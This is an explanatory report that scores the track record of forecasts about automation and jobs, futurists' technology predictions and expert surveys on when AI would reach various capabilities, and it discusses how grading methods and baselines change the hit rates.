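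People with the same job title do different things. Freund and Mann point out that automation has historically changed the tasks within jobs long before it eliminated the jobs. Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers report what they do at work, such as giving presentations or dealing with customers. They estimated how the automation scores of American workers varied with those tasks and with traits such as education, then used the result to score every worker in the survey. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks said they worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. For retail sales staff, the two figures were 92 and 4 per cent.

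The cut-off at 0.7 magnifies the difference. If 100 clerks work in an occupation with a score of 0.98, Frey and Osborne count all 100 as high risk. If a worker-level model spreads the same clerks between 0.4 and 0.9 and puts 25 of them above 0.7, the count drops to 25, even though most of the others still score above a half. A large part of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent comes from many workers moving from just above the cut-off to somewhat below it. A later OECD study in 2018 used finer job codes and got 14 per cent.

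The lower estimates also have weaknesses. They rely on workers' descriptions of their own tasks, and a task that involves meeting people may still be automatable, as checkout work was with self-service machines. They also use Frey and Osborne's labels for 70 occupations, including the one for accountants.

### The theories against the official projection

Atalay compared these methods over 2010 to 2019, using 100 medium-sized groups of occupations. He calculated each method's R², the percentage of the variation in growth between occupations that the method accounts for. R² would be 100 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a useless one.

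| Method | Variation explained, 2010–19 |
|---|---|
| BLS projection | 25.6% |
| Frey and Osborne's automation scores | 18.5% |
| Scores for how easily firms could move the work abroad | 6.5% |
| BLS and Frey–Osborne together | 33.9% |

For 2000 to 2010, the BLS projections explained only 16.3 per cent. All these figures would be lower for more finely divided occupations.

Frey and Osborne's scores did respectably, explaining almost three-quarters as much as BLS's projections without taking account of ageing, trade, consumer demand or anything else that BLS models. They also add 8.3 points to what BLS explains, which suggests that BLS gave too little weight to automation. However, the workshop took place in 2013, three years into the test, so part of that success was not a forecast. Atalay also estimated the weights for the combined method on the same years that he used to judge it. He has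 since used those weights to project occupations to 2029, which will be a fairer test.

The effect was much smaller than the word "automatable" suggests. Atalay estimates that an occupation's share of the workforce would typically rise by about 10 per cent over the nine years if its automation score was 0, and fall by about 12 per cent if its score was 1. Total employment grew by about 15 per cent over the same period, so even in the riskiest occupations the number of jobs hardly changed on average.

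Coelli and Borland tested whether the Frey–Osborne scores improve on the older theory, which divides jobs into routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual. They found that from 2013 to 2018 the scores added nothing to that division. This is compatible with Atalay's result, because in his data the scores have a correlation of 0.79 with a measure of routine work, where 1 would be perfect. Most of what the scores added to the BLS projections was therefore probably the older theory, which Frey and Osborne had set out to replace.

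Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, extended the check to 2019–24 for 70 occupations. Employment rose by an average of 8 per cent in those that Frey and Osborne had rated low risk, and fell by 6 per cent in the moderate group and 3 per cent in the high-risk group. Employment of models, a tiny occupation with a risk score of 0.98, grew by 131 per cent. Without models, the average fall in the high-risk group would also be about 6 per cent. The scores distinguished low-risk jobs from the rest, but not moderate-risk jobs from high-risk ones. The sample is also unusual, because Broady and colleagues started from the 80 occupations where an AI assistant appeared most or least useful.

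### Why the changes were larger than projected

In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, Heppner (2024) concludes that BLS often gets the direction of change right but underestimates the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In the most striking case, the number of data scientists grew by 553 per cent, when BLS had projected 23 per cent. Heppner recommends that BLS start from the historical trend, justify any departure from it and publish ranges instead of single figures.

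Atalay's regressions allow a check on that factor. In a regression of actual changes on a single forecast, the spread of actual changes divided by the spread of projected changes equals the slope divided by the square root of R². For 2010–19 that ratio is 1.079 divided by 0.506, or 2.1, and for 2000–10 it is 2.3, both within Heppner's range.

But a slope near 1 means that where BLS projected growth 10 points above average, actual growth averaged about 10 points above it, so BLS was not simply too timid. A forecaster who can foresee only a quarter of the variation should make forecasts that vary less than the outcomes do. Doubling every projection would have made the spread look right but increased the average squared error by about a quarter. BLS's main failing is that it publishes a single number that looks much more certain than it is, so Heppner's proal to publish ranges is the most useful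 one.

The method can give little warning of a steep decline, as it did for telemarketers. BLS projected that their numbers would fall by 11 per cent over 2008–18. Two years later it projected growth of 7 per cent for 2010–20, but their numbers fell by about half.

### Looking for an automation revolution

Writers who warned of a wave of automation in the 2010s often cited jobs such as truck driver, cashier and paralegal. Michael Handel collected 27 such occupations for BLS in 2022. They employed about 31 million people in 2008, a fifth of all American workers. BLS had projected that their employment would grow by 7.8 per cent by 2018. It grew by 7.5 per cent, slightly more than employment as a whole.

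That close match came from two errors that cancelled out. Handel separated ten occupations that only robots and AI could plausibly threaten, such as translators and warehouse labourers, from those that ordinary computing had already affected. The first group, which included the jobs that writers said the new machines threatened, grew by 13.9 per cent instead of the projected 8.7. The second grew by 2.7 per cent instead of 7.1. The number of computer programmers fell by 41 per cent, when BLS had projected a fall of 3.

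Handel also calculated how fast jobs would have to disappear for 47 per cent of them to go in twenty years. An occupation that shrinks by about 25 per cent per decade loses 44 per cent of its jobs in two decades. From 1999 to 2018, only 101 of 669 occupations shrank that fast. Most were small, and together they had held 9 per cent of jobs in 1999. A general decline at that pace would have no precedent in these data, so a forecast of one needs strong evidence, though the lack of precedent doesn't prove it can't happen.

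*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) tested whether the features of the jobs being automated had changed, as they should have if a new kind of machine had begun to take over. It used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of job were between 1999 and 2019, and tried to predict the ratings from pay, employment, two published measures of vulnerability to automation and 251 job characteristics. Pay, employment and the vulnerability measures together explained about 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings, but added little to the best 25 job characteristics. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* reports that the best model did not change over the twenty years.

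Jobs that became more automated did not see systematic changes in pay or employment either. This could be because automation had little effect, or because it added jobs where demand was elastic and cut them where it was not. The ratings are also coarse and end in 2019. The test is good evidence against the claim that a revolution was under way in the 2010s, but it does not cover the effects of generative AI since then.

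### Was 47 per cent a forecast?

Frey and Osborne say their figure was not a forecast of job losses. They wrote in the paper that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". In a 2018 reply to critics, they complained that people had read the figure as predicting an employment apocalypse. They said they had estimated only how exposed existing jobs were to new technology, without setting a timeframe or counting the new jobs that would appear.

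The reply is partly fair, since the disclaimer was in the paper from the start. But the paper also suggests a period, "perhaps a decade or two", and says that high-risk occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", so readers had grounds to see a forecast in it. Handel, a careful reader, treats the figure as a forecast that 47 per cent of jobs would go within twenty years.

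The figure is very hard to score as a statement about what machines could do. In 2013, experts judged whether the equipment of that time could do a job's tasks if enough data were available. Nobody has since checked whether machines can do all the tasks in the 702 occupations, and employment figures can't settle it, because a firm may keep its workers when the machine costs more.

The scores ranked occupations better than chance. On their own they did worse than the official projection, but they improved it when Atalay combined the two. They did not improve on the theory of routine work. Headlines treated the figure as a forecast of job losses, and that forecast was wrong at ten years, since American employment rose from about 144 million in 2013 to about 161 million in 2023. The longer period ends in 2033, which is still seven years away.

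## Scoring the futurists' lists of predictions

A fair hit rate needs a complete set of predictions, and futurists' books often supply one. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a former nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Graders have since scored that list, the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers and the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others. The hit rates they report range from 3 to 94 per cent, and much of that spread comes from how the predictions were graded.

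### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade each prediction on the list. The grades were 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for one that was plain wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" A prediction counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

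That rule is stricter than it looks, because an item rated 2 by seven panellists and 3 by one would average 2.125 and fail.

The panel gave its highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. The four lowest-rated predictions were nuclear explosives for mining, cheap missile defence, and two versions of human hibernation, one lasting hours or days and the other months or years. The experts disagreed most about vague items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

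Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than their results justified. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 items to come true, or only that they thought most had good odds. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book next lists 25 "less likely" innovations that Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so the "very likely" items should all be above 83 per cent.

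If Kahn and Wiener gave every item a 92.5 per cent probability, their Brier score is 0.47. Even if "very likely" meant only 65 per cent, the score is 0.29, still worse than the 0.25 for giving every item 50 per cent. A list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything but a set of predictions, although Kahn and Wiener said their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

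The book's economic scenarios were also too optimistic. Its main projection raised American output per head from about $3,600 in 1965 to about $10,200 in 2000, in 1965 dollars. The actual figure was about $7,700. Extending the growth rate of 1950 to 1965 would have given a little over $8,000, which is closer because growth slowed after 1973. For the same reason, extending the trend would have been more accurate than Simon's income forecast. Kahn and Wiener also sketched, as one possible future, a leisure-oriented society in which people worked about 1,100 hours a year, in four-day weeks with 13 weeks of holiday. American workers averaged roughly 1,800 hours in 2000, so if the sketch counts as a forecast, it was about 700 hours too low. A forecast that mid-1960s hours would continue would have been off by less than 200.

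### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a small consultancy, Arb Research, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he says he chose the three because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right. The choice may still favour good forecasters a little, since science fiction that dates badly is less likely to stay famous.

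Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. Its researchers and hired contractors gave each prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was wrong. They also rated difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for "prescient, no trend to go off". Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated predictions did on average.

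| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate counting them as misses | Difficult items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, written for Arb, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who got about half right with specific claims. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. Karnofsky put Heinlein at about 35 per cent, slightly above the figure in his own table, and thought many of the hits obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. Heinlein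 also predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two was bound to count as a hit.

The difficulty ratings are less useful than they seem. If they were accurate, hit rates should fall as difficulty rises, but Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult items than on the rest. The small samples may fully explain this. The top grade is also badly worded, because hardly anyone would call a prediction "prescient" if it had turned out wrong.

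The software engineer Dan Luu objects to Arb's grading. Arb marked as right a statement that computers "may well" foster creativity, which would have been true whatever happened, and a series of questions about computers in professional sport, which predicted nothing. Luu also argues that near misses should count as misses, and that leaving them out of the calculation inflates the forecaster's score. These criticisms are fair, and the table shows that counting near misses as misses lowers Asimov's score by nine points. Luu concedes that the three writers still did much better than the futurists he graded himself.

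### Luu's stricter grades

Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing people whose records he already knew, and he graded their predictions by himself. He read each prediction as written, so every part of a compound prediction had to be true, and he left out predictions that something "may" happen.

Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right in *Futurewise* (1998). John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, probably the most widely read of the group, made predictions that were too vague to grade.

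Since nobody on the list did well, Luu added some people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits is a source of bias. One was Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine checkable predictions about computing in 2004, of which Luu counted four and a half as right. That 50 per cent is not strictly comparable with the other scores, both because of how Luu chose him and because Yegge was writing about his own field and mostly only five to ten years ahead. Luu replies that the futurists came nowhere near 50 per cent on their short-range predictions either. If he gave credit for getting the direction right, he would score Yegge at seven or eight out of nine, so lenient scoring alone can add roughly 30 points or more.

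### Kurzweil at 86 per cent and at 7

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019 and later decades. He graded the chapter on 2009 himself. He first counted 108 predictions and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Later, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

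Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, then divided the same material into 172 statements and asked nine independent volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, also graded them.

| Grader | Predictions | Share counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 94% |
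| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% (46% false) |
| The second group | 172, for 2009 | 30% (57% false) |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2019 | 7% |

Strictness alone can't explain the gap between the first and last rows. Luu graded a Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, had cited it in support of the 86 per cent. But Kurzweil's figure covers one chapter about 2009, while most of the Wikipedia items are about 2019 and only about fifteen cover 2009. Luu showed that Diamandis had cited the wrong evidence, but the 7 per cent doesn't apply to the chapter Kurzweil graded. The volunteers provide a better check because they graded that chapter. They gave Kurzweil between a third and a half of the score he gave himself, even though they also counted statements that were only "weakly true". Their check is imperfect, since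 many of them came from one online community and few graded every statement.

The predictions for 2019 did much worse when 34 volunteers graded 105 of them in a second round. Karnofsky reports that the volunteers judged 52 per cent flatly false, and that false and weakly false verdicts outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu dismisses the round's figure of 12 per cent flatly true because it is a share of all the votes and volunteers could skip questions. He prefers to average the votes on each prediction, and finds that only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true".

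Luu is right that 12 per cent of votes is not the same as 12 per cent of predictions. But the volunteers cast 3,078 of a possible 3,570 votes, so the skipped questions probably changed little. His own method is also harsh. If three-quarters of the volunteers call a prediction true and the rest call it false, its average score is 2, or "weakly true".

Some of Kurzweil's missed predictions came true later. He expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s, but they became practical about twenty years later.

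Kurzweil thinks a prediction should lose little credit for coming true late. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires convincing human judges that it is a person, by 2029. If one passes in 2033, he argues, Kapor will win the money but Kurzweil's vision will have been "essentially correct", because his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. This is a reasonable way to choose between two visions of the future but a poor way to grade dated predictions. It is also an odd position for Kurzweil, who says he took up forecasting because inventions mostly fail because of bad timing.

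### One prediction under both standards

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009, computers with sharp displays would range in size from "rings and pins and credit cards" to a slim book. He marked this prediction "essentially correct", citing book-sized computers and e-readers, a computer worn on the wrist, and the iPod nano, which was not much larger than a credit card and which people wore on their clothes.

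Luu marked it false, writing that only the book-sized computers existed and that the prediction joined its items with "and", not "or". He was also grading Wikipedia's paraphrase, which says that people "use" personal computers of these sizes. That is a claim about adoption, while Kurzweil's own sentence can be read as a claim about capability, meaning only that such computers exist.

Kurzweil's original wording helps him a little, but the full prediction still fails. On the capability reading, the book passes, and a generous grader could also pass the credit card and the pin because of the iPod nano. The ring fails because his evidence doesn't include one. The sentence therefore scores 0 out of 1 if every part must be true, 1 out of 4 if a strict grader scores each part separately, and 3 out of 4 if a generous grader does.

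"Essentially correct" is the only grade this prediction should not get. Kurzweil used that label for predictions he thought would come true within a year or two, and sixteen years later most of the smart rings people wear have no screen.

How a grader splits sentences into separate predictions can affect the score as much as how strictly they read them. Kurzweil gave the same grade to a prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, arguing that processors with several cores would soon push the count past twelve. One of Armstrong's volunteers had to mark as true the statement that local roads were "still predominantly conventional". In the book, that statement only qualifies the false prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but counting it separately raised the score from zero to 50 per cent.

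Automation doesn't settle how to count or score predictions either. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked a language model to list the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, and it found anywhere from 6 to 17 on different runs. A stronger model was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven got the same score Arb had given.

### What a hit rate means without a baseline

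Even a perfectly consistent hit rate would not measure how good a forecaster was. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something drastic. For example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. Caplan's record is a good reason to distrust the people who bet against him, but his method can't predict a big change until it is nearly certain.

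Denying every prediction is too crude a baseline for judging the futurists, although they all did worse than it, as Simon did. Someone who answered "not by 2000" to all of Kahn and Wiener's innovations would have been right about 55 times, against their 45. Denying every one of the three novelists' predictions would have been right 53 to 68 per cent of the time. But the denier would not have named a single new technology that would exist in 2000, while Kahn and Wiener named about 45. The annual State of AI Report (2026), which has been right on 31 of its own 59 predictions, or 53 per cent, makes the same point about its record. Most of its predictions are about unlikely events, so predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing".

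A better baseline would be what informed people thought at the time. Suppose two forecasters each make ten predictions and get five right. If informed people gave each of the first forecaster's predictions an 80 per cent chance, they expected eight to come true, so the forecaster did worse than the informed people. If they gave each of the second forecaster's predictions a 10 per cent chance, they expected only one to come true, so getting five right is remarkable.

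Nobody has such figures for these books. Muehlhauser points out that no one in 1967 asked a group of experts how likely the hundred innovations were, and Karnofsky says that without a benchmark he had to judge for himself whether the novelists' results were good. His verdict of "fine" is therefore an opinion about how hard the predictions were, and Luu's harsher view of Kurzweil is partly based on the same kind of opinion. Luu thinks Kurzweil's hits were mostly safe predictions, such as that the world economy would not collapse and that hearing implants, whose use was already growing steadily in 1999, would be widely used by 2019.

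Hindsight can bias graders who try to supply the missing baseline today. A volunteer in Armstrong's project thought it obvious that China would be a powerful economy by 2009, but another reader replied that in 1999 it could easily have stalled, as Japan had. A third remembered reading Kurzweil's book at school when it came out and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. Those notes would be the kind of evidence that is missing, but the reader had left the book at home when they went to college.

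## Scoring expert forecasts of what machines would be able to do

Nobody recorded how likely informed people thought the futurists' predictions were, but there are better records of what experts expected from computers. Researchers have polled their colleagues since 1972 about when machines would match people, and more recently have asked for probabilities and deadlines that anyone can check. Experts have erred in both directions, expecting some abilities too early and others too late.

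### Dates that passed

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, is the usual example of an expert who predicted too much too soon. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the reporter. The article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to explore the moon.

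Minsky's undisputed forecasts did not come true either. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before they had. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". It had not been by 1997, even allowing a generous thirty years for a generation.

Minsky's most checkable forecast was about conversation. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) quotes him as expecting that in ten years "we may have something with which we can carry on a reasonable conversation". ChatGPT appeared in 2022, 48 years after the forecast date of 1974. Minsky also said it might take only five years if people worked hard, or might never happen if they loafed, so strictly speaking his forecast could not be proven wrong.

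More cautious people made the same mistake. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had taught a computer to beat him at checkers, scoffed at the idea of machines with a will of their own. Yet he thought that in "twenty years or so", or around 1984, businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. He was nearly forty years too early. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive development in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his forecast back, expecting a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

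Production engineers used a more careful method in 1975 and did no better. Their international research institution ran a Delphi survey, a repeated anonymous poll in which experts see the group's answers after each round and may revise their own. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, reprints the main results. The panel reached good consensus on 94 events, and 24 of them pointed to a computer-run automatic factory well before the end of the century. The median dates were:

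- 1980 for software, in wide use, that would automate every step in making a part;
- 1985 for the full automation of complete manufacturing plants under a central computer;
- 1990 for more than half of new machine tools to belong to computer-controlled systems with automatic handling of parts.

The predicted event had not happened by any of the three dates. A few plants have since come close to the second description. At one in Japan, Fanuc's robots have built other robots for weeks at a time without workers since about 2001. If such plants count, the panel's forecast was 16 years too early, but for ordinary factories it is still false after 41 years.

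Baudin calls the method "subjective group-think". Repeated rounds bring the answers closer together but can't correct an assumption the whole panel shares. This panel assumed that one central computer would run everything, at a time when small computers were already taking over machine control on the shop floor.

### How far ahead experts placed human-level AI

Minsky and Good were not typical. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer at fifty years, which is further ahead than in almost every poll since. No machine could do everything an adult can by 2022, so the median was too early, but it was a much better forecast than the famous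 ones. It was also imprecise, because respondents apparently had only five dates to choose from.

The best-known study of such dates, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), is less reliable than its reputation suggests. It reduced each of 95 published predictions of human-level AI to one year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from those that had already failed.

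Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and others rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and several others counted as experts in one place and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions.

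| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The gap between groups is therefore large, although each group is small. The clustering remains, mainly among futurists and people working on general AI, who probably chose that work partly because they thought general AI was near. Publication adds to the effect. People who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

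One popular explanation for the clustering, that forecasters hope AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, does not fit the data. If it were right, their dates should fall near the end of their own expected lives, but only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of that point. Their other explanation, lack of feedback, is more convincing. Experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, which they can't do with a forecast twenty years ahead.

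### Tasks that were supposed to stay human

Some experts instead underestimated machines, although they seldom gave dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that no program could play even amateur chess. This was roughly true at the time, since Burck had written a year earlier that no program played much better than an advanced novice. But in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus.

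The remark rested on an argument that programs searched through possible moves, which multiply at each step until there are too many to check, while a good player sees at once which part of the board matters. In chess, faster searching turned out to be enough. The program Belle reached master level in 1983, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second.

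Dreyfus's forecasts were much more accurate outside chess. Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus's report but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. When Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he usually meant a computer following the hand-written rules of the time, and such programs never learned to converse.

Levy and Murnane's 2004 book set a similar limit at tasks that people cannot reduce to rules. One of their examples was a truck driver's left turn against traffic, because the driver combines sights, sounds and the feel of the pedals in ways nobody can spell out. In 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars had driven on public roads with a person ready to take over. In 2020, 16 years after the book, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

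Their theory allowed for this, because it covered both rules that a programmer writes and rules that a statistical model, including a neural network, estimates from past cases, as in software that judged mortgage applications. They misjudged how many tasks contain patterns that a machine can learn. They had also hedged with the words "at least today".

David Autor, their former co-author, knew by 2014 that machines were becoming able to drive. His paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) names the obstacle to automation after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Autor described two ways round it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, as in warehouses where robots carry whole shelves to human pickers, or they can let the machine learn from examples. But he thought the remaining challenges "immense", and he listed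 tasks that were hard to program. The table dates the end of each limit by the first convincing success, not by wide use.

| Task | Named as hard by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left across traffic | Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Fell by 2020 |
| Writing a convincing legal brief | Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Fell about 2023, though models still invent some cases |
| Inserting a stent near the brain | Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Holds: a doctor still guides it |
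| Identifying a bird at a glimpse | Autor, 2014 | Fell about 2015, when Cornell University released a program that did it from photographs |
| Writing a persuasive paragraph | Autor, 2014 | Fell between 2020 and 2022 |
| Forming a hypothesis about something poorly understood | Autor, 2014 | Fell in 2025, when a Google system proposed an explanation of gene transfer that a laboratory had found but not published |
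| Picking mixed goods in a warehouse | Autor, 2014 | Partly fallen: Amazon said in 2025 that a new robot could handle about three-quarters of its kinds of item |
| Breaking an egg into a bowl | Autor, 2014 | Robots do it in demonstrations, not reliably in any kitchen |
| Replacing a broken windscreen | Autor, 2014 | Holds |

Machines could do the tasks on Autor's list that need only words or images within about eleven years, and could identify birds within one. They still can't do most of the tasks that need hands, as Simon's 1960 ranking of tasks would suggest.

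### The large surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the group AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will be able to do various things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest round, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. Each respondent's forecast for a milestone consisted of three years, each paired with the probability that machines would reach the milestone by then. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

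The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date hardly changed in the first six years. It then moved 13 years earlier in the one year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, so the respondents were reacting to progress more than anticipating it.

The wording of the question matters almost as much as the evidence. When the team asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date was 2116, although both should happen at about the same time. Asking for the year that matched a given probability produced a date 17 years away, while asking for the probability in a given year produced one 34 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a different team, asked about machines that could collectively do almost all economically relevant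 work, which is easier than doing every task, so its dates are not directly comparable.

The narrower questions are easier to score. In 2016, respondents expected machines to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so in 2022. In 2023, they expected machines to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026.

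| Forecast | Predicted | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1964: a reasonable conversation with a computer | 1974 | 2022 | 48 years too early |
| Delphi panel, 1975: fully automated plants | 1985 | 2001 at the earliest | At least 16 years too early |
| AI researchers, 2016: a good high-school essay | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| AI researchers, 2023: a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too late |

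The last error is remarkable because the forecast was only three years old. The respondents put the chance of such a proof by 2050 at one half, so they did not rule out an earlier one.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for probabilities on 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups greatly underestimated how well AI would do on all four of the questions about AI tests.

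| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84 (lower is better). A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The four results are not independent, because one unexpected advance in language models would raise all four.

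Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, though the no-change rule would have done badly on the AI questions.

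Forecasters a few years later did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast the best benchmark scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. They were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40 per cent forecast, 40.7 actual) and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks (1.1 against 1.13). They were too low on hacking contests (62 per cent against 82) and on using ordinary computer programs (60 against 72.6), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs (88 against 80.9). Most of the forecasters were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, but the group still forecast only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies reached.

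### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. It describes, month by month, how AI that writes software might speed up AI research until machines far surpass people by the end of 2027. Because the scenario includes numbers and dates, the group could start grading it within a year.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 and was still below 85 at the end of the year. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario.

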